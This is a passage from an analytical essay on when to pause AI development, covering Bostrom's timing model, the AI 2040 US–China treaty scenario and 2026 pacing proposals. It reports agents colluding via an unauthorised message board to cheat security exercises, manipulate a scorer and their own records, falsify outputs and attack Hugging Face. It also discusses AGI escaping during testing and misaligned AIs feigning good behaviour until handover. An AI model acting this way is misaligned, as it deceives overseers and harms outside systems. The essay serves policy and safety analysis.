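Counting ordinary deaths changes the answer greatly. McAleese guesses that a year's delay removes far more risk from AI than it adds from nuclear war. In Bostrom's model, the same guess implies that launching at once is better, because a year of ordinary deaths slightly outweighs the one percentage point of safety gained. Carlsmith's test for further delay likewise assumes a yearly loss of about 0.1%, compared with Bostrom's 2.5%.

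However, Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for the near future. Deaths of 170,000 a day come to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. His constant rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths early, since most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. At 0.8%, with an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best delay is about eleven years instead of eight months. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best delay should be somewhat less than eleven years, but still far more than eight months.

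### Discounting, quality of life and the worst off

Many people care less about benefits in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life now, and a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice from 97% to 44%.

Bostrom then adds two changes. The first makes life after a successful launch twice as good as life today, which favours launching sooner. The second, which favours caution, gives each additional year of life less value than the one before, since ten more years matter more to someone who expects thirty than to someone who expects 1,390.

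| Initial risk and yearly safety progress | Basic model | With a 3% discount rate | And life twice as good | And diminishing value of extra years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch at once | 1.1 years |
| 50%, 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80%, 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

The prospect of better lives has a limited effect on how long it is worth waiting. With a 3% discount rate and safety progress of 10% a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching immediately if the risk were above about 34%, because a short wait would make people more likely to reach that future.

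The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch. One could object that the young should come first because a seventy-year-old has already had a full life. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of poor health and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

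### Pausing after AGI exists

These models assume that people could launch AGI today and that safety research proceeds at a constant pace. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also has a version with two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before full deployment.

During Phase 1, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work on AGI. In Phase 2, they have the AGI and can test it in a closed environment, change it, and use its abilities for safety research. Bostrom expects progress to be very fast for a few months and then to slow as the easier problems run out.

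In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, Phase 1, the period before AGI exists, lasts five years, and the risk falls by 5% a year. Once AGI exists, the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 50%, it falls to 39% by the end of Phase 1 and to 20% after another 1.3 years, when the best choice is to launch. The best pause after AGI exists is under four months if the risk starts at 5% and five years if it starts at 95%.

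Bostrom also considers the case where people can shorten Phase 1. With an initial risk of 50% in the same scenario, it would be best to skip Phase 1, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. People would accept six more percentage points of risk to prevent five years of ordinary deaths. With an initial risk of 80%, shortening Phase 1 brings no benefit. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

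Another version includes safety tests. Nobody knows at first how dangerous the AGI is, and researchers run a new test each time they cut the risk by a fifth. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause by two years. Bostrom concludes that developers should plan how to respond to evidence instead of fixing a date. This approach resembles Carlsmith's red and green lights. The tests help only if developers are willing to act on bad results.

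The case for a late pause depends on the burst of progress in Phase 2, and Bostrom chose the rates of progress as illustrations. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an October 2026 paper on pacing AI, treats the timing of safety research as an open question. Stronger models can make the research more productive, and the paper assumes that older findings lose value as capability grows. If half of what researchers know survives each unit of growth in capability, only an eighth survives three units. But early research protects people during more of the development that follows. Bostrom's main model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch.

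An AGI might also escape while researchers were testing it. The break-ins by Claude models happened during tests, and an AGI could do far more damage. Carlsmith prefers to pause in the sweet spot, before AI can take over, while Bostrom's pause may come after that point. In one table, Bostrom doubles the death rate during Phase 2, which affects an individual's chances as much as a 2.5% yearly risk that the AGI escapes and kills everyone. In the scenario above, the best pause stays at 1.3 years if the initial risk is 50%, but falls from nine months to under four months if it is 20%. A late pause can therefore be worthwhile despite a small risk of escape, but not if the AGI is very likely to break out.

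### How a pause could do harm

Nobody can simply choose the launch date, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. They include:

- People may decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped.
- Work may move to secret projects, less careful countries or the military.
- Chips and algorithms may keep improving, which would make progress dangerously abrupt when the pause ends.
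- The world stays exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI.
- Enforcement may require surveillance and controls that push the world towards totalitarianism.
- If governments ignore the warnings and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to those who gave them.
- A temporary pause may become permanent.

The last could happen without anyone intending it. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades.

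Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead over competitors. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But that lead is now a few months at most, much shorter than the 1.3 years in the example. A longer pause would need government involvement, which makes several of the dangers on the list more likely. For two countries that are equally advanced in AI, Bostrom suggests a limited agreement to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

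One commenter replied that most of the list describes failed pauses, and that a successful one would also stop research on algorithms and continue until there was a consensus that AI was safe. MIRI's draft treaty bans such research. Still, anyone who campaigns for a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail. It is hard to avoid all the dangers at once, because weak enforcement would encourage secret projects, while strict enforcement would concentrate power and make a permanent ban more likely.

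### Future generations

Most critics object that Bostrom leaves out everyone who is not yet alive. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, added that even people alive now care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and that many want the world to continue or their children to be happy.

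Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting perspective as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a more complex view and is worth studying separately. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and Bostrom's earlier work showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count.

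Even a little concern for future generations lengthens the wait. The commenter who corrected Bostrom's table also calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. Every delay in the basic table grows by at least four years. With an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the delay grows from eight months to eleven years, and people can still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

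### A 97% chance of extinction and the death of 97% of people

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes in a footnote that p can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. A 97% chance that everyone dies therefore counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people, chosen at random, while the rest live long lives. A commenter argued that almost everyone would regard the second option as monstrous. But anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer it, because the survivors could have descendants.

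Bostrom answered that the simple model only calculates when a launch would raise life expectancy and was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He suggested that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to advance. Random killing would also leave people with very unequal outcomes, whereas extinction would affect everyone equally.

His first point does not remove the problem, because launching is still the best choice in the more complex models at risks of around 20%, and killing a fifth of humanity would also be monstrous. The difference between killing people and allowing them to die may matter for a government deciding whether to intervene, but it is a much weaker defense for a company that knowingly launches a system with a one in five chance of killing everyone.

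Other critics point out that death is not the worst outcome. *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a LessWrong post about the paper, gives an example that ordinary people could easily imagine, the permanent victory of their political enemies. AI that obeyed a small group might keep everyone else in servitude for centuries. If that were as bad as a long, healthy life is good, each percentage point of the probability of servitude would cancel one percentage point of the chance of success.

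### Consent

A heart patient can refuse the operation, but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, argues that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a complete ban, but he finds it shocking that Bostrom does not mention consent.

Bostrom replied to Kulveit that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that a similar analysis could inform whoever ends up deciding about AI. He expects the actual decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. His reply explains why the calculation might be useful, but it does not give anyone the right to act on it on everyone else's behalf.

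Häggström also says that readers will take the paper as support for racing ahead, and he accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to deny responsibility by disclaiming any policy recommendation. Bostrom accepted in the discussion that people might well quote the paper that way.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

Advances in medicine would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom imagines that we become confident the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Most people could then expect to survive a fifty-year delay, during which researchers could reduce the risk from AI to a very low level.

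In one case in his tables, the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI exists, before anyone deploys it. For an initial risk of 50% in the two-phase scenario, the best pause then grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years. If the initial risk is 80% and people discount the future only slightly, it grows to 22 years.

A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medical progress is, although it could overturn his main results. Others raised cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait. He thinks existing preservation methods may be good enough but doubts that many people will use them. He also notes that research on ageing has moved slowly.

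AI short of superintelligence might speed up that research, which Bostrom counts as another reason to pause as late as possible. But new drugs still need years of clinical trials, so if AGI arrives within a few years, there may be little time for medicine to lower the death rate first.

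## AI 2040: a ten-year interval under a treaty between the US and China

In Bostrom's main example, the best length for a pause after AGI exists is 1.3 years. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended a pause of about five years, during which AI systems as capable as the best human experts would work on alignment. The pause comes towards the end of a longer slowdown that the US and China enforce together, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

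*AI 2027* was a forecast, but *AI 2040* recommends a course of action, called Plan A, that includes the treaty. It then predicts what would follow if governments adopted the plan, including an economic boom. Its six authors put the chance that anything like Plan A will happen at 3–15%.

*AI 2040* presents its plan as a story because its writers think most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the US makes only good decisions in the scenario, while every other country behaves naturally, which includes cheating when it benefits from doing so. The scenario can help show whether Plan A might work if an American president wanted it, but it is very little evidence that a president will want it.

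### From the treaty to the pause

AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election, and in 2029 the president proposes a joint slowdown to China. China's leaders accept. They too worry about unemployment, unrest and rogue AI, and they fear what the US might do to them if it built superintelligence first.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a scenario in which the US and China don't trust each other, so they start by counting chips. Companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100 chips, worth about $100 million, declare them first. Within a year, the two governments have accounted for the holdings of every company with more than about 2,800, which is 0.001% of the world's AI computing power. In the meantime, all training of new models stops, though people can still use existing ones. Each country installs devices in the other's data centres to check that the halt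 is being observed. By the end of 2029, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power, and most other countries have joined the treaty.

The chips, including new ones from the few factories that make them, go into licensed data centres that inspectors from the other side can audit.

Training resumes in 2030 with almost all research in public. Companies have to publish how they train their models, so outsiders can look for dangerous methods, or for loyalties that a company has secretly trained into its AI. In the subtitle of *Total research transparency would be nice*, on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra writes that people could learn what is scary and stop doing it. Publication also weakens the incentive to race, since a company that finds a better algorithm has to share it with its competitors. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with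 the leaders. Companies keep the finished models private, because a secret project could download one and use it to speed up its own research.

The treaty also sets a ceiling on AI capability, which the US and China raise together, at the same rate. They try to get most of the progress from extra chips instead of better algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't undo the discovery of an algorithm. The ceiling stops rising in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field. The AIs work inside secured data centres, where people and other AIs monitor them. According to AI 2040, this arrangement can contain systems of this level but not a superintelligence.

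This is roughly the sweet spot Carlsmith hopes for. Nobody yet knows whether the AIs are trustworthy, so their early research has to help people tell real alignment work from work that only looks good. After that, huge numbers of copies of the AIs can spend years on the rest of the problem.

### Life between 2030 and 2040

AI progress in this period is slow only by comparison with an intelligence explosion. Output grows by about 50% in 2032, when 3% is a normal year for the US. Machines take over most jobs, and the US government shares out the fees that companies pay for permits to run chips and robots. It calls the payment a citizen's dividend. Hamamoto gives these figures from the current version of the scenario, in 2025 dollars:

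| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done by AI and robots, by value | About 20% in 2032 | About 85% in 2035 |
| Adults with jobs | 52% in 2033 | 17% in 2038 |
| Dividend for each American adult | $45,000 in 2032 | About $1 million in 2035 |
| Average dividend outside the US | $1,200 in 2032 | $9,000 in 2035 |

*AI 2040* presents the last row as a concession to political reality rather than as fair. It also describes the exact numbers as uncertain, and they have changed between versions. In Alexander's introduction, the dividend starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, puts only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. In a footnote that a reader quotes under the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s,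 an average of 70% a year.

Growth this fast could upset the balance the treaty depends on. If the US grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years. The treaty therefore confines AI-run industry to special zones that all sides monitor.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute suspects that 50% growth in one year is "science fantasy". In *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the economic forecast is optimistic but thinks slower growth would hardly change the recommendations. He is mostly right, since inspectors can count chips at any rate of growth. But if machines took jobs as quickly as in the scenario while output grew slowly, the government could not afford such large dividends, and voters would have good reason to turn against the arrangement.

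### Why the slowdown cannot last

Alexander gives three main reasons why the treaty has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

Treaties tend to weaken or collapse over time. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, but the last of them expired in 2026 after a suspension in 2023. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI Futures Project's own analysis gives Plan A's treaty a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the annual risk is constant, it is about 6.3%, and the treaty has a 27% chance of staying intact for twenty years and a 14% chance for thirty.

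AI 2040 estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 280 million H100s when the counting starts, so the 1.5% that inspectors miss would equal about four million H100s. By its calculations, a country using these chips in secret would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage over its rivals.

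By the arithmetic behind MIRI's draft treaty, four million H100s working together could finish a training run of 10²⁸ operations in about a month. The estimate of a decade therefore makes sense only if a secret project would spend most of its time working out what to train. It could not easily use the best legal AIs to help, because the authorities monitor their use. In a comment under *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project reaches top-expert-dominating AI undetected before 2040 at about 10%.

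**Training dangerous AI takes less computation over time.** Suppose training a dangerous system takes a million chips in 2030 and a university could hide a hundred. The treaty would become unenforceable once the computation needed had fallen 10,000-fold. At the rate Carlsmith cites, a halving every eight months, this would take about nine years. If the restrictions on algorithms stretched each halving to two years, it would take about 27. Better chips would shorten both periods. Stopping this progress completely might require authoritarian controls on research, or slower growth across the whole economy.

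In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander adds a limit that the scenario leaves out on how long the delay can last. The longer the delay, the more risk builds up from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers, which is called state risk. He thinks this limit alone would allow a somewhat longer wait than the others, but still decades rather than centuries.

### The handover in 2040

The treaty is meant to get people to a point where they can safely stop relying on it. Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that the top-expert AIs are aligned, governments give those AIs what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government, which includes control of nuclear weapons. Humans keep the policy layer, so an American president or Chinese leader would still make everyday decisions. But an AI would refuse an order to launch missiles for no reason or to help with a coup.

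The main dangers of going too slowly, such as cheating and nuclear war, come from people misusing their power. AIs that can block this misuse remove much of the time pressure, so the handover comes before superintelligence. If the AIs then said they needed until 2100 to be sure of aligning a superintelligence, Alexander would let them take that long. The scenario starts its intelligence explosion soon after the handover, but he says this is only to keep the story moving.

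People probably could not reverse the handover if it went wrong. By 2040 the AIs run so many institutions and so much equipment that humans could no longer shut everything down.

So the evidence has to be very good beforehand. In the scenario alignment has become a science by 2038, with standard methods for making an AI honest. At best, researchers replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it is aligned, or at least that it will accept correction. Without a proof, a convincing case would need:

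- theories that correctly predicted for years how each new model would behave
- tests that reliably caught faults which other teams had planted on purpose
- agreement between researchers who used AIs from different companies and countries
- good behaviour by AIs that had a real chance to seize power and believed nobody could stop them

The last kind of evidence is the most relevant and the hardest to get. A misaligned AI that recognised a test would behave well until the handover, and giving it a real opportunity to misbehave would be too dangerous. Agreement between different AIs helps less if their developers all learnt from the same published research, because they could share a mistaken theory of the kind that worries Bowkis and colleagues. AI 2040 describes a faster handover than its authors would prefer, according to Mowshowitz.

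### Plan A and its alternatives

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the six authors, published an earlier version of Plans A to D in 2025, which sorted them by how much political will exists to deal with the risk. *AI 2040* adds Plan S, for "shut it all down". The table comes from Hamamoto's reproduction of the supplement comparing the plans. Its third column gives the time from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take over.

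| Plan | What happens | Time to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance of the plan happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China slow down together and publish their research | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 2 years with cyberattacks, 3 with physical attacks | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
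| C+ | American regulation slows the companies | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | Governments stop frontier development indefinitely | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

Eli Lifland made the estimates of time and outcomes, and the last column shows the range across five authors. Lifland has little confidence in the precise figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

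Estimates of takeover risk differ most for the plans in which nobody slows down much. Under Plan C, Greenblatt puts the risk at about 20%, while Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at roughly 70%. Under Plan D, the estimates range from 45% for Greenblatt to 90% for Kokotajlo. Under Plan A, they all fall between 19% and 30%. The forecasters therefore agree that Plan A is fairly dangerous, but disagree about how much it would reduce the risk.

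Even so, a small change in the odds of a treaty could matter. On Lifland's figures, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would cut the overall risk of takeover by 4.7 points. The supplement also estimates a million researcher-years of safety work under Plan A, compared with 200 under Plan D.

Plan B buys time at the risk of war. The authors also worry that a government could adopt Plan B's sabotage but drop its slowdown. Plan C gives small, hurried safety teams a few extra months. Plan D leads to a race like the one in *AI 2027*, and all five authors who gave estimates consider Plan D the most likely.

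All these versions of the rival plans are the authors' own. In a list of suggestions for further work (*Plan A*, Larsen 2026), Thomas Larsen says that nobody has publicly worked out another plan as a scenario in nearly as much depth, and that he would like to see competing ones. Until those exist, the comparison depends heavily on the judgement of people who have spent months developing one of the options.

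### Whether China and the US would agree

Alexander thinks China would have good reason to sign, because an enforced tie is better for it than losing the race. Friedman replies that a common danger doesn't create a bargain both sides can accept. Plan A gives Chinese companies access to American research and time to catch up, which would make it hard to sell in Washington. Beijing would see a treaty that protected the American lead as containment.

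The scenario's terms allot 35% of computing power and robots to the US, 20% to China and 45% to everyone else, but one commentator whom Mowshowitz discusses expects China to accept equality in AI and never a permanent American advantage. If that is correct, Mowshowitz thinks there may be no deal that both countries would sign, though he adds that many peace treaties looked impossible until they happened.

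A reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread objected that a treaty could be bad for China's leaders even if it was good for the country, because Xi Jinping and his circle would lose power while ordinary citizens became rich. The reply was that these leaders would be worse off without a treaty, since they have too few chips to win the race and an American superintelligence might remove or even kill them. That argument is strong if they expect superintelligence soon, but according to the same reply, both governments still treat AI as an ordinary economic and military technology.

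The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) is suspicious for the opposite reason, arguing that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law. Plan A already assumes that China will try to cheat, so the objection matters only if inspections would miss the cheating, which they might. Friedman reports that the project's own assessment found that core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring had either not started or was not on track, although the scenario needs nearly complete coverage within about three years.

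American agreement is no more certain. Friedman points out that private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money and the Senate has to approve a formal treaty. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought an alarmed government would be more likely to take over the AI companies, which is a simple election promise. AI 2040 also predicts strong opposition from the leading companies.

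By September 2026, fear of an AI catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Donald Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But holding a meeting is a much smaller step than admitting inspectors, and time may be short. At a US Senate hearing on 30 September, Kokotajlo guessed that AI had about a 50% chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028, according to Hamamoto. If that happens, a treaty signed in 2029 could come too late.

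Friedman would start with hotlines, advance notices and limited inspections of civilian data centres, and treat something like Plan A as a distant goal. The authors moved partly in this direction in August, when they suggested that the US might first regulate its own companies, for instance by making them wait before using new models for AI research, and then try to extend the rules to other countries.

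### What happens if the treaty collapses

By 2034 the scenario's world has the equivalent of 60 billion H100s, about 200 times as many as at the start of the treaty. Tom Davidson calls this the problem of dry tinder, because if the treaty collapsed, the race would restart with far more hardware and with AIs close to the top human level. *A short summary of AI 2040* cites AI 2040's estimate that the step from top-expert-dominating AI to superintelligence takes only two months on its default path.

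AI 2040 proposes mutually assured compute destruction. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the US builds its own in Mongolia, so each country's chips sit where its rival could easily seize them. If the treaty broke down, the US and Canada would move to capture China's data centres, and China would destroy its chips to keep the US from getting them. The US would likewise destroy its chips in Mongolia.

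Returning to the 2029 level of AI computing power would require destroying about 99.5% of the chips. If 5% survived, the world would still have ten times as much AI computing power as when the treaty began.

The arrangement could also help cause a collapse. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side can still retaliate after a surprise attack, usually from submarines. Data centres in Mongolia could not survive such an attack, so Friedman expects a false alarm to tempt each side to seize or destroy chips before the other does. He also doubts that Canada and Mongolia would agree to be used as convenient locations.

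Larsen accepts much of this. In a supplement, he argues that building more data centres is a good idea only if fast progress has large benefits, the inspections are reliable and the destruction would work. Nobody has tested the inspections or the destruction. A more cautious version of Plan A could keep the treaty and the public research but allow far fewer new chips. The secret projects would then be larger relative to the legal ones, but there would be much less to destroy.

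If the treaty collapsed, researchers would still keep what they had learnt about alignment. The world would be safer than in 2029 only if that knowledge had grown faster than the danger from the extra hardware.

### A breakthrough on ordinary hardware

Counting chips does not help if somebody finds a way to build superintelligence with very few of them. One critic in the AI Futures Project's thread thinks such a discovery is likely and would make it a crime to share new ideas about AI algorithms. The critic points out that Google published the transformer and other companies built on it.

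The AI 2040 team replies that Plan A does try to slow research on algorithms. The team also fears that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Lukas Finnveden raised another problem in the thread. If American and Chinese officials watched each other's research in private, both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm, and either could then run it secretly. In a separate reply, under *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, the team argues that sudden leaps using little hardware appear to be rare, citing the long and so far unsuccessful effort to copy the design of the brain.

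That record is reassuring only while humans do the research. In 2035 the scenario has enormous numbers of AIs that match top experts, and some of them could look for this kind of algorithm. The plan therefore depends on regulators noticing and stopping such work. Romeo Dean, a co-author, has acknowledged that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation, because publication alone might not discourage the research enough.

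A sceptic in the thread imagined how regulation might fail. An Indian company publishes a vague paper on making its AI smoother to use. Some academics suspect the model has also become smarter and write to the American regulator, which has 200 staff and many complaints about bias and a data centre that harms fish. By the time anyone investigates, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that the new models may be more inclined to scheme, and the president has to decide whether this is worth a confrontation with several governments. The sceptic doubts that such a system could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

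Another critic, Mitchell Porter, thinks the danger would come from the legal AIs, because millions of AI geniuses would not stay under anyone's political control for years. The authors reply that if systems at this level prove too hard to control, the pause should come earlier, at whatever level is safe. That is sensible, but people would have to discover the problem in time, and weaker AIs would do less of the alignment research that the pause is for.

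### Whether a longer halt would be better

The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a detailed version of Plan S. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to such a halt and thinks it might be better than Plan A. A halt is simpler, so regulators with little expertise are less likely to get it wrong.

AI 2040 still favours Plan A, arguing that even a well-run halt could collapse within a decade or so. Researchers would have learnt less by then, because they would have had only weaker systems to study and to help them.

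The choice between Plan A and a halt depends on how long the halt would have to last. With a 6.3% risk of failure each year, Plan A's treaty has a 49% chance of staying intact from 2029 to 2040. If a halt needed thirty years to solve alignment because it had no help from top-expert AIs, its yearly risk of failure would have to be below 2.4% for it to be more likely to last than the treaty. But a halt avoids the danger of running those AIs, so someone who thinks they would probably escape should prefer it even if it is less likely to last.

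One reader suggested making a halt more durable by destroying the chip factories, the machines that equip them and a large share of existing chips. If the treaty then failed, the world might need 10–20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again, leaving time to negotiate a new treaty. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that 100,000 hidden chips could be decisive in a world without data centres, though they would give a country little advantage in a world full of them. The reader answered that chips wear out after about five years and that spies would probably discover a secret project.

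Others, including Yudkowsky and Soares, would use a long halt to raise human intelligence before anyone returns to alignment. The author doubts that this would make people more careful, because many of those now racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent. He also thinks that raising a whole population's intelligence substantially would take at least forty years. A treaty with a 6.3% yearly risk of failure has only about a 7% chance of lasting that long.

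## Pacing the frontier: the attempts of 2026 to gain time

No government has signed anything like Plan A or MIRI's halt. During 2026, though, the heads of several AI companies began to say publicly that development was going too fast, and Anthropic held back some of its work. The measures it has adopted so far would gain days or weeks.

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the interval the adolescence of technology and thought that slowing down was unrealistic. In September he argued for slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it, which he calls pacing, and in November he proposed laws to bring this about.

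### From adolescence to a slowdown

Amodei's January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", describes a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" for humanity (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The danger is that people are about to receive enormous power before their institutions are mature enough to handle it. Amodei pictures that power as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", an image that Quartz counted twelve times in the essay.

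In his January essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought the method for building powerful AI was too simple to suppress, and he expected authoritarian countries to continue if democracies slowed down.

By June Amodei was more worried about the speed of politics. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello. The same month, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown because AI might soon be able to improve itself without human oversight, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,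 2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps build the next generation of AI. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which supports his claim of a speedup, if not its exact size. The second is the July incident between OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

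### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of security exercises in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden "flag". Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how these agents came to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face.

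Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). The agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, but wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would disqualify them for it, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. Some tried to manipulate the scorer or the records of their own actions. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

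Some agents deliberately ended their own attempts at the exercise to gather information for the "collective". Agents falsified outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts, although the ones the investigators saw were all obvious trial runs. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. An unreleased OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". The sacrifices fit that description, but the agents were devoted to passing a test, and wanting power does not appear among their main reasons. In that respect they resemble the reckless Claude models in Anthropic's incidents. Unlike those models, these agents cooperated. More than fifty agents that were supposed to be working separately were sharing discoveries within a few hours of the first message.

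The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of the report, which beSpacific (2026) reproduces. They read about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from a single week. OpenAI has since said that agents had been using such message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded those events from the investigation, along with the extent of the break-in and the quality of the company's safeguards. The findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did and why, but little evidence of how easily OpenAI could have stopped them.

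The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could, within 6–12 months, take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no probability for this. He thinks every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists several other incidents from that summer, including one in which OpenAI agents got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents.

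### Why time is worth more now than in 2023

An open letter called for a pause in 2023, but Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so studying them would have taught researchers little about aligning advanced AI.

Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment.

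Carlsmith and Bostrom give much the same reason for pausing late, with the same drawback that a model may escape while researchers study it. Amodei's argument also covers only one use of the time. He wants a slowdown partly for public deliberation, which would have been just as useful in 2023. Three years of practice at inspecting data centres would also have made today's slowdown easier to enforce.

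### Three steps and five principles

The September essay proposes three steps, which need not happen in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators such as METR continuing access much like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as the finished models. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
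- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

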